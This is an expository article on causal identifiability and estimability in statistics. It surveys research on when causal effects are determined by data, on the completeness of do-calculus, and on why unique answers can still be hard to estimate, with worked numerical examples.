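An analyst who asks whether an effect is identifiable may want to know

- whether the data would determine it whatever positive distribution they turned out to have,
- whether the distribution that the analyst actually has determines it, or
- whether the probability of one particular outcome after one particular treatment has a unique value.

ID answers the question about all positive distributions. If it fails, some distribution leaves the effect undetermined, but the analyst's own distribution may not.

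*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* proves this with a graph that has the arrow X → C, arrows from A, B and C to Y, and the arcs X ↔ A, A ↔ B and B ↔ C. The arcs connect X to its child C, and ID fails. X can affect Y only through C, but Y may depend on A, B and C together, and the data don't determine their joint distribution after do(x).

Let A have the values 0 and 1, and suppose that in the observed distribution

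- Y is independent of C given B among cases with A = 1, and
- Y is independent of B given C among cases with A = 0.

When A = 1, neither C nor X then makes any difference to Y, so these cases contribute P(A=1, y) whatever we do to X. When A = 0, only C matters, and its distribution after do(x) is P(c | x). Therefore

P(y | do(x)) = P(A=1, y) + P(A=0) Σ P(c | x) P(y | A=0, c), summed over c

For example, suppose A is a fair coin, P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.6, and P(C=1 | X=1) = 0.9. When A = 0, suppose Y = 1 with probability 0.8 if C = 1 and 0.2 if C = 0. Then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.67 in every model with this graph and this distribution.

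The analyst can check the two independences from the observed distribution instead of assuming them. Y shares no hidden cause with A, B or C, so P(y | a, b, c) is the mechanism for Y, and the observed distribution determines whether it has this special form. A finite sample can't establish an exact equality, but if the disregarded variable never changes the probability of Y by more than δ, all models that produce the observed distribution give effects within δ of one another.

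If the observed distribution is known, the analyst can also substitute its probabilities into the circuit. In one of the paper's examples, where ID again fails, the circuit then simplifies to the constant 0.28, so every model that fits gives this value.

In some graphs, such as the bow pattern, the lower and upper bounds on P(y | do(x)) never meet if the distribution is positive. The paper proves this by constructing a pair of models for each such distribution.

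### One treatment value and one outcome

Policymakers considering a speed limit on all streets may not care what would happen if they removed every limit. Chen and Darwiche therefore ask when P(y | do(x)) is identifiable for one particular pair of values x and y but not for all pairs.

Another example also involves a company, where employees' ages and degrees are hidden. Age affects experience and job level, and having a degree affects job level and salary. Experience and job level also affect salary. The company ignores degrees when it sets entry-level salaries. The question is what would happen if everyone had at least ten years' experience.

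For entry-level employees with low salaries, the answer is

P(entry, low | do(10+ years)) = P(entry) P(low | entry, 10+ years)

Experience has no arrow to job level in this graph, so changing experience doesn't change the share of entry-level jobs. The degree, which was the obstacle to identification, doesn't affect pay in those jobs.

For senior employees, the degree does matter. Their experience gives information about their age. Among people with the same job level, age gives information about the degree, because both influenced the job level. Senior employees with long experience may therefore have a different mix of degrees than other senior employees, and the records don't show the mix.

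The counterexample pair uses two higher job levels, one of which we can call senior. Both models have these features:

- Age and degree are fair coins, and older employees have at least ten years' experience while younger ones have less.
- 1% of employees are entry-level, and half of these have low salaries.
- Above entry level, the job level and the degree together reveal the age.

In model 1, salaries above entry level are low with probability 0.99 if experience agrees with the age revealed in this way, and with probability 0.01 if not. In model 2, they are low with probability 0.99 whether or not the two agree. Experience always agrees with age in the records, so the models produce the same data, but they differ under the intervention, which makes experience disagree with age for half the employees.

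| Probability after do(10+ years) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level and low salary | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Senior and low salary | 0.248 | 0.490 |

If we know only the graph, without extra knowledge like the rule about entry-level pay, an effect that is unidentifiable for one choice of values is unidentifiable for every choice. Suppose two models fit the graph and agree on the observed distribution but disagree about the effect of x′ on y′. For any other values x and y, we can swap the names of x and x′, and of y and y′, in both models. The renamed models still fit the graph and agree on the observed distribution, but they disagree about the effect of x on y.

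In the company, renaming job levels would produce models that ignore degrees at some other level, which violates the assumption about entry-level pay. Renaming also changes the observed distribution, so the renaming argument doesn't apply when that distribution is fixed. This is why the hospital that gave every patient a drug could learn the effect of giving it but not of withholding it.

Chen and Darwiche compared identifiability for one choice of values with identifiability for all values on 200 random graphs, each with 50 variables, in which the measured variables were binary. They added a context-specific independence to each arrow with a chosen probability. When this probability was 0.2, their algorithm identified effects for one choice of values in 4 more graphs than for all values. When it was 0.8, the difference was 16 graphs. The algorithm can miss identifiable effects, so the true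 differences may not be the same.

### Groups that share hidden mechanisms

So far the data have been independent draws from one distribution, so once we know that distribution, one patient's record doesn't help predict another's outcome. In *Do Finetti*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study exchangeable data, where the records may be related but their order doesn't matter. They assume that each mechanism has its own hidden parameter, independent of the others, and that the variables in a single record share no other hidden cause.

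For example, suppose a clinic treats either 20% or 80% of its patients and is either good or poor at treating them, with all four combinations equally likely. Treated patients recover with probability 0.9 in a good clinic and 0.5 in a poor one, and untreated patients with probability 0.3 in both. If we treat a patient in a clinic we know nothing about, the chance of recovery is 0.70. If we know that another treated patient recovered there, the clinic is more likely to be good, and the chance rises to 0.76. If the other patient did not recover, it falls to 0.57.

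In such data, an effect that is conditional on other records needs its own formula. For X → Y, Guo and colleagues derive

P(y₁ | do(x₁), x₂, y₂) = P(y₁ | x₁, x₂, y₂)

where the subscripts stand for two patients in the same clinic. With independent data the right side would be just P(y₁ | x₁). For graphs without hidden common causes within a record, they give a general version of the truncated factorization, which keeps together the factors for records that share a mechanism.

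Related records can also make up for a missing graph. If we had one patient from each clinic, X → Y and Y → X would fit the data equally well, but they imply different effects. With two patients per clinic, the graphs make different predictions:

- Under X → Y, whether the first patient recovered gives no information about the second patient's treatment, once we know the first patient's treatment. In the example, the second patient gets treatment with probability 0.68 if the first did, whether or not the first recovered.
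- Under Y → X, the first patient's treatment would give no information about the second patient's recovery, once we know whether the first recovered. But when the first patient recovered, the second recovers with probability 0.61 if the first got treatment and 0.43 if not.

The data therefore rule out Y → X. Guo and colleagues state a theorem that the distribution identifies causal effects in this setting even when no graph is given. The theorem requires the mechanisms to differ between clinics in a way that is detectable in the data. If the hidden parameters never vary, the data are independent and both graphs fit.

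In 100 repeated simulations, the algorithm recovered the graph and estimated effects close to the true ones. The standard formula for independent data gave wrong estimates even with the true graph.

### Records that never repeat

In the clinics, each pair of patients is a new draw from the same joint distribution. A single time series may not provide repeated draws, because each of its variables occurs only once. Rabel and Runge (2026) argue in *Symmetries and Causality* that defining identifiability as "determined by the observed distribution" is no longer useful in that case.

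Suppose the value at each time n in a series has its own mean μₙ. The joint distribution of the series determines every μₙ, so each one is identifiable under Pearl's definition. But the analyst only ever gets one observation for each mean.

We can sometimes estimate the effect of an intervention even when we can't estimate the observed distribution. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a normally distributed step with mean b and variance 1. The variance of the position after n steps is n, so the distribution of two successive positions never converges to one that we could estimate from repeated observations. But the mechanism is the same at every step, so we can estimate b by averaging the steps. If we set the position to x, the next position is normal with mean x + b.

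Rabel and Runge therefore look for repeated mechanisms instead of repeated draws from one joint distribution. They call a conditional distribution directly identifiable if it is the same across a collection of observed cases that grows without limit, even if the distribution of the conditioning variables differs from case to case.

This matters for a system X → Z → Y observed at many sites and on many dates, where the mechanism for Z differs between sites and the mechanism for Y between dates. For site s and date t, the effect of X on Y is P(y | x, s, t), which is correct but rests on a single record. A better way is to learn the first mechanism from all dates at site s, learn the second from all sites on date t, and combine them:

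P(y | do(x), s, t) = Σ P(z | x, s) P(y | z, t), summed over z

With 100 sites and 100 dates, each factor is estimated from 100 records. The two formulas give the same number if we know the distribution exactly, so a definition based on that distribution cannot show why only one is usable.

The same approach applies when a factory plans to replace one step of a repeating production process and has tested the new step separately. The analyst learns each step from the data in which it repeats, then links the steps to predict the output. Rabel and Runge's method finds every identifiable effect when the data are independent and the interventions are ordinary. For other kinds of data, they offer only conjectures about whether it does.

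## Whether a unique answer can be written as a formula or estimated from data

An identifiable quantity is a function of the observed distribution, but this function may have no convenient formula, and a finite sample may not be enough to approximate it. For causal effects in a known graph, the ID algorithm gives a formula whenever the effect is identifiable. ID requires the joint distribution of all the measured variables, and a formula may be harder to find when only parts of that distribution are available.

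### What it means for do-calculus to be complete

The 2006 proofs that do-calculus is complete relied on algorithms that find every identifiable effect. Kivva and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this method can't show whether the rules are complete for a new problem until someone finds a complete algorithm for it. They therefore define completeness without reference to any algorithm.

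In their definition, an identification problem consists of a causal graph and a list of available distributions. Identifiability has Pearl's meaning, except that the two models must agree on every distribution in the list, which need not include the full observed distribution. Both models must satisfy full positivity. An effect is "do-identifiable" if a finite sequence of steps turns it into an expression that contains only distributions from the list. Each step must apply one of the three rules of do-calculus or one of four ordinary rules of probability:

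- The probabilities of all values of a variable add up to 1.
- Summing over a variable removes it from a joint distribution.
- A joint probability is a conditional probability times a marginal one.
- A conditional probability is a joint probability divided by a marginal one.

Besides applying the rules of do-calculus, the analyst may rearrange sums and products but may not introduce new quantities. Do-calculus is complete for a problem if these steps can express every identifiable effect in terms of the observed distribution.

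Kivva and colleagues prove that the earlier completeness results hold under this definition. These results cover effects identified from the observed distribution, from several experiments that each set some of the measured variables and observe the rest, and from such experiments within a subgroup. The proof writes each operation of the known algorithms for these problems as a sequence of permitted steps.

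Kivva and colleagues then let the list contain distributions over any subsets of the measured variables, after any interventions. They call this universal identifiability and show that the rules are not complete for it.

### An answer that the rules cannot reach

The counterexample uses the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, in which only U is hidden. The analyst knows P(X,Z), P(X,T) and P(Z,W) and wants to find P(w,t), so the problem involves no interventions.

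For example, suppose family background U affects a person's education X and diet Z. Education affects whether the person has an office job W, and diet affects whether a blood test T is normal. Three anonymous surveys of the same 900 people each record two of these facts. The first covers education and diet, the second education and the blood test, and the third diet and the job. We want to know how many people have both an office job and a normal test, which no survey recorded together. With invented numbers, the surveys fit into one table:

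| | Poor diet | Fair diet | Good diet | Normal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low education | 150 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Middle education | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| High education | 50 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Office job | 120 | 150 | 180 | ? |

The graph implies that

P(w, t) = Σ P(w|x) P(x, z) P(t|z), summed over x and z

Only the middle factor comes directly from a survey. The other two may differ between models that agree on all three surveys, but the uniqueness proof shows that the total is the same.

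1. Fill in the formula with the first model's values.
2. For each z, the sum of P(w|x) P(x, z) over x is P(z, w), which the third survey gives. Replacing the first model's P(w|x) with the second model's therefore doesn't change the total.
3. For each x, the sum of P(x, z) P(t|z) over z is P(x, t), which the second survey gives. Replacing the first model's P(t|z) with the second model's doesn't change the total either.
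4. The formula now contains only the second model's values, so the two models agree on P(w, t).

To compute the answer, we look for weights that make the weighted sum of the three education rows equal the office-job row, and apply the same weights to the last column. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 work, since 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 120, and the other two diets also match. The missing number is 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.8 × 150 = 198, or 22% of the population.

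Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 also reproduce the office-job row, and they give 198. So 20% of people with low education have office jobs in one model and 30% in another, and we can't tell from the surveys which is right. Kivva and colleagues prove that neither P(w|x) nor P(t|z) is identifiable here, so a method that identifies each factor separately would fail. Even weights of 0.45, 0 and 1.05 give 198, although 1.05 can't be a probability.

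The general procedure is therefore to solve a system of linear equations and multiply any solution by the known values of P(x, t). Kivva and colleagues note that solving the system cannot be meaningfully interpreted as manipulating probabilities.

### Why no sequence of rules gives the answer

To prove this, they use a simpler family of models in which all four measured variables take the values −1 and 1. A number c measures the association between X and Z, a that between X and W, and b that between Z and T. Then

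P(x, z) = (1 + c·xz)/4

P(x, t) = (1 + cb·xt)/4

P(z, w) = (1 + ca·zw)/4

P(w, t) = (1 + cab·wt)/4

The surveys give c, p = cb and q = ca. The answer depends on cab, which equals pq/c when c is not zero. If c = 0, then p and q are also zero and pq/c is undefined, but the answer is still unique because every P(w, t) is 1/4.

The rules only add, subtract, multiply and divide, so any expression they produce here is a ratio of two polynomials in c, p and q. They also divide only by probabilities, which are positive, so the expression must have a value in every model, including those with c = 0. Suppose some ratio R₁/R₂ always equals P(W=1, T=1). Then for c > 0,

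pq·R₂ = c(4R₁ − R₂)

This holds throughout a region of values of c, p and q, and two polynomials that agree on such a region agree everywhere. We can therefore set c = 0 to get pq·R₂(0, p, q) = 0 for all p and q. So R₂(0, p, q) is always zero, including at p = q = 0. But R₂ can't be zero there, because the class includes the models with c = 0 and the ratio must have a value in them. So no such ratio exists, and therefore no derivation exists.

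In this binary case, two formulas are enough. If X and Z are dependent, we use pq/c. If they are independent, so are W and T, and P(w, t) = P(w)P(t). Excluding the independent case from the class would not make the rules sufficient, because they would still produce only expressions that have a value at c = 0. The rules have no way to solve an equation for an unknown. Kivva and colleagues compare this with polynomials of degree five or higher, which have roots but no general formula for them in radicals.

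### Pearl's remark about large samples

After defining identifiability in 1995, Pearl wrote that it means the causal effect can be "estimated consistently from an arbitrarily large sample". An estimator is consistent if, as the sample grows, the probability that its estimate falls within any given distance of the truth approaches 1. Pearl's remark is correct for an identifiable effect among discrete variables with a positive distribution. The sample frequencies approach the true probabilities, and the ID algorithm's formula divides only by positive numbers, so its value approaches the true effect.

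In the same article Pearl named sampling variability as a limitation of his method. He called deriving a formula "a first step", to which the analyst should add confidence intervals and significance levels. He also allowed stronger assumptions during estimation. In the smoking example, if the equations are linear and the errors normal, estimating the front-door formula reduces to estimating two regression coefficients.

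### The objection that identifiability is only uniqueness

Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, object to treating "identifiable" and "estimable" as synonyms. They describe a common division of labour in which researchers first decide by formal logic what the data can reveal, then ask statisticians for a good estimator. They compare this with Jacques Hadamard's three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Identifiability is the uniqueness condition. They call a quantity estimable if it is identifiable and the function from the observed distribution to its value is "sufficiently continuous". If the function is discontinuous, an arbitrarily small error in the distribution can cause a large error in the answer.

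One of their examples has no confounding, so that P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x). Suppose that at some value x the probability that Y is at most y is simply y, for y between 0 and 1. The density of Y is then 1 everywhere. Now compare the cumulative distribution

y + h·sin(y/h)

whose density is 1 + cos(y/h). With h = 1/(200π), the two cumulative distributions never differ by more than 0.0016. But the second density is 2 at y = 0.5 and 0 at y = 0.505. Making h smaller brings the cumulative distributions closer together, while the density keeps swinging between 0 and 2.

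Their other example is the average of an outcome with no upper limit. Raising the outcome of one person in a million from 0 to 10 billion raises the average by 10,000, but a sample of 10,000 people would almost certainly miss that person.

These examples prove that uniqueness doesn't imply continuity, but the same problems would arise in a perfect randomised trial. The problems disappear if we choose a slightly different quantity or add a mild assumption. The probability that Y is at most 0.5 barely differs between the two distributions in the first example, and a small change in the distribution can't change the average much if Y has known limits. The case against the two-stage approach is stronger when estimation is harder in observational data than in a trial.

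### An effect that is easy to estimate only if treatment is randomised

*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) presents such a case, based on a 1997 result by James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov. A measured variable W affects both treatment X and outcome Y, and there is no hidden common cause. At every value of W, between 10% and 90% of patients get the treatment, so positivity holds and the back-door formula identifies the effect of X on Y. But W is continuous, so no two patients have exactly the same value.

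Suppose W is a severity score between 0 and 1, with its range divided into a billion equal bins. In model G, half of the bins are "high" and half are "low", in no particular pattern. In model H, W has no effect on anything.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of treatment | 0.9 in high bins, 0.1 in low bins | 0.5 |
| Chance of recovery | 0.9 in high bins, 0.1 in low bins | 0.82 if treated, 0.18 if not |
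| Recovery among the treated | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Recovery among the untreated | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Effect of treatment on the chance of recovery | 0 | 0.64 |

With the exact distribution, we could compare treated and untreated patients in the same bin, and the back-door formula would give the right effect in both models. But with 1,000 patients, the chance that at least two share a bin is about 1 in 2,000. If none do, we can't use the sample to tell the models apart, and no estimator can be close to both 0 and 0.64.

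More patients would eventually solve the problem for a billion bins, but the class also contains models with a trillion. No estimator of the effect is *uniformly* consistent. Such an estimator would have, for any desired accuracy, one sample size large enough for every model in the class. Pearl's remark still holds in the weaker sense that, in any one fixed model of this kind, an estimator that compares patients within ever narrower ranges of W approaches the true effect as the sample grows. Nobody can say in advance, though, how many patients it needs.

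Some identifiable quantities have no estimator with even this weaker kind of consistency. In a contrived example, the graph is X → Y with no hidden common cause, and Q is 1 if P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is rational and 0 if it is irrational. The observed distribution determines Q, so Q is identifiable. For any estimator with values between 0 and 1, the average value at each sample size varies continuously with the probabilities of X and Y. But a sequence of continuous functions cannot converge to 1 at every rational number and to 0 at every irrational one, so no consistent estimator of Q exists.

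Randomisation solves the problem in models G and H because the researcher then knows each patient's chance of treatment, called the propensity score. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator counts each treated patient who recovers as 1 divided by this chance, and then averages over all patients. In model G, treated patients who recover make up 40.5% of the population in high bins and 0.5% in low bins, which gives

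0.405/0.9 + 0.005/0.1 = 0.5

This is the true recovery rate if everyone gets the treatment. In model H, the same calculation gives 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, which is also correct. If the propensity scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, Aronow and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.14 with 10,000 patients, however complicated the scores are.

In an observational study, the analyst needs further assumptions instead. Aronow and colleagues list several in use, such as that the outcome or the propensity score varies smoothly with W, or that only a few of many measured variables matter. The exact observed distribution would show whether such an assumption holds, but a sample can't rule out bins too narrow to detect. They conclude that trials deserve a special position even among studies whose effects are identifiable, disputing Pearl's comment that there is no need to "put them on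 a pedestal". They add that recommender systems often assign treatments at random without recording the probabilities, and that recording them would make the effects easier to estimate.

### Positive probabilities can still be too small

With discrete variables and a positive distribution, an identified effect varies continuously with the distribution, but it can vary steeply. For the back-door graph, Bellot (2026) proves in *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* that moving a small amount of probability from some combinations of values to others can change the effect by at least the order of that amount divided by the smallest value of P(x|z).

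Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition and that doctors treat one in a thousand of them, or one in 10,000 of the population. If all of these treated patients recover in one model and none in another, their observed distributions differ by 0.0001. But the estimate for everyone with the condition comes from these few patients, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) differs by 0.1. A sample of 5,000 patients would probably contain none of them.

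Bellot's bound for graphs with hidden common causes is larger still. In the smoking example, the front-door formula's dividing factor gives a multiplier of 4 for the effect of not smoking, compared with 2 for the ordinary cancer rate among non-smokers. Maclaren and Nicholson cite an earlier calculation by Leonard Schulman and Piyush Srivastava showing that, in some discrete models, the identification procedure can be extremely sensitive to small errors.

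Bellot adds that the choice of estimator can create further instability. Suppose two models fit the data almost equally well and imply effects of 0 and 0.6. An estimator that reports the better-fitting model's effect can jump from 0 to 0.6 after a tiny change in the data. If we instead average the two effects, weighting each by how well its model fits, a shift in the weights from 51:49 to 49:51 moves the estimate only from 0.294 to 0.306. However, neither model implies an effect of 0.3, and the weights also depend on how plausible we considered each model beforehand.

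### What speaks for identifying first

Identification is still necessary despite these results. An analyst who skips it may try to estimate a quantity that can't be determined from any sample. The extra assumptions used in estimation, such as smoothness, can't make an identifiable quantity unidentifiable, because they only rule out models.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much we can learn from the first stage. Maclaren and Nicholson argue that restricting the class also restricts the causal questions we can answer, so we can't know what is estimable without knowing more about the functions than a graph provides. In *Models, identifiability, and estimability in causal inference*, Maclaren acknowledges that not everyone equates identifiability with estimability, but thinks the mistake is common enough to need correcting. Pearl's 1995 article contains both the remark that can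 be read as equating them and the warning about sampling variability.

*Enough?* (Dimmery and Munger, 2025) replies to a later version of the paper by Aronow and colleagues. It calls their statistical argument "unimpeachable" but notes that if the extra conditions hold, estimated propensity scores approach the true ones and observational studies can recover the effects. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how complicated real propensity scores are. Aronow and colleagues say that in their experience these are often complicated, but also that it is often hard to tell whether they are simple. Dimmery and Munger find both intuitions plausible and call for research that measures how complicated the scores are, rather than relying on intuition. They also point out that a trial usually provides evidence about one sample at one place and time, so knowing the propensity scores doesn't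 show that the result holds elsewhere.

### Defining identifiability by a search for an estimator

*Computational Identifiability* (2026) replaces the question of uniqueness with a direct test of whether estimation works. The analyst chooses a prior distribution over causal models, a set of candidate estimators, an error tolerance ε, and a permitted failure rate δ.

The quantity is identifiable in this sense if some estimator in the set comes within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, taken over models drawn from the prior and data drawn from those models. In most of the paper's experiments, the estimator is a neural network. It is trained on datasets generated from thousands of models to predict the true effect, which can be calculated from each model. It is then tested on new models from the same prior to measure how often its prediction is within ε of the true effect.

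Such a test can distinguish between cases that Pearl's definition treats alike. In one graph, an analyst may adjust for nothing, for Z₁, or for both Z₁ and Z₂, and each choice identifies the effect. Which choice gives the most accurate estimate depends on the equations. With datasets of 1,000 observations, the typical errors were:

| Prior over models | No adjustment | Adjust for Z₁ | Adjust for Z₁ and Z₂ |
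|---|---|---|---|
| Binary variables with random probabilities | 0.0444 | 0.0443 | 0.0425 |
| Random neural networks with normal noise | 0.9024 | 0.9588 | 0.9218 |

The best choice was to adjust for both variables under the first prior and for nothing under the second, though the margins are small.

Another test combined observational data affected by a hidden common cause with data from an experiment. Adding the experimental data improved the estimates, especially when the hidden cause was strong. But using only experimental data gave worse results than using only observational data. The experiment set the treatment to values between −1 and 1, while the target was the effect of raising everyone's natural treatment level by one unit.

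A third experiment tried to estimate the effect of a treatment on each individual when an unmeasured trait changes that effect. Estimation succeeded only when the data included pairs that showed the same individual with and without treatment, which are normally impossible to observe. Even then, the result depended on the network's design. With 100 observations, one design explained 47% of the variation in individual effects and another explained 89%. In some cases, increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 observations made the estimates substantially worse. The paper stresses that the verdict depends on the search, since a failed search may only mean that the network or its training was inadequate.

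The larger change from Pearl's definition is the replacement of "any two models" with an average over the prior. In the coin models, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) equals 0.5 + a/2, where a is the probability that Y copies X. The data carry no information about a, so the effect is not identifiable in Pearl's sense. But if the prior contains only models with a between 0.4 and 0.6, the effect lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Always guessing 0.75 then gives an error of at most 0.05, so the effect counts as identifiable with ε = 0.05 even though this estimator ignores the data.

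The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the prior gives models G and H equal probability, and the pattern of bins in G is chosen at random. The back-door formula identifies the effect in both models. But a sample of 1,000 patients almost never shows which model is true, and no estimate can be within 0.3 of both possible effects, 0 and 0.64. Whichever estimators the analyst tries, about half of the estimates will miss by more than 0.3.
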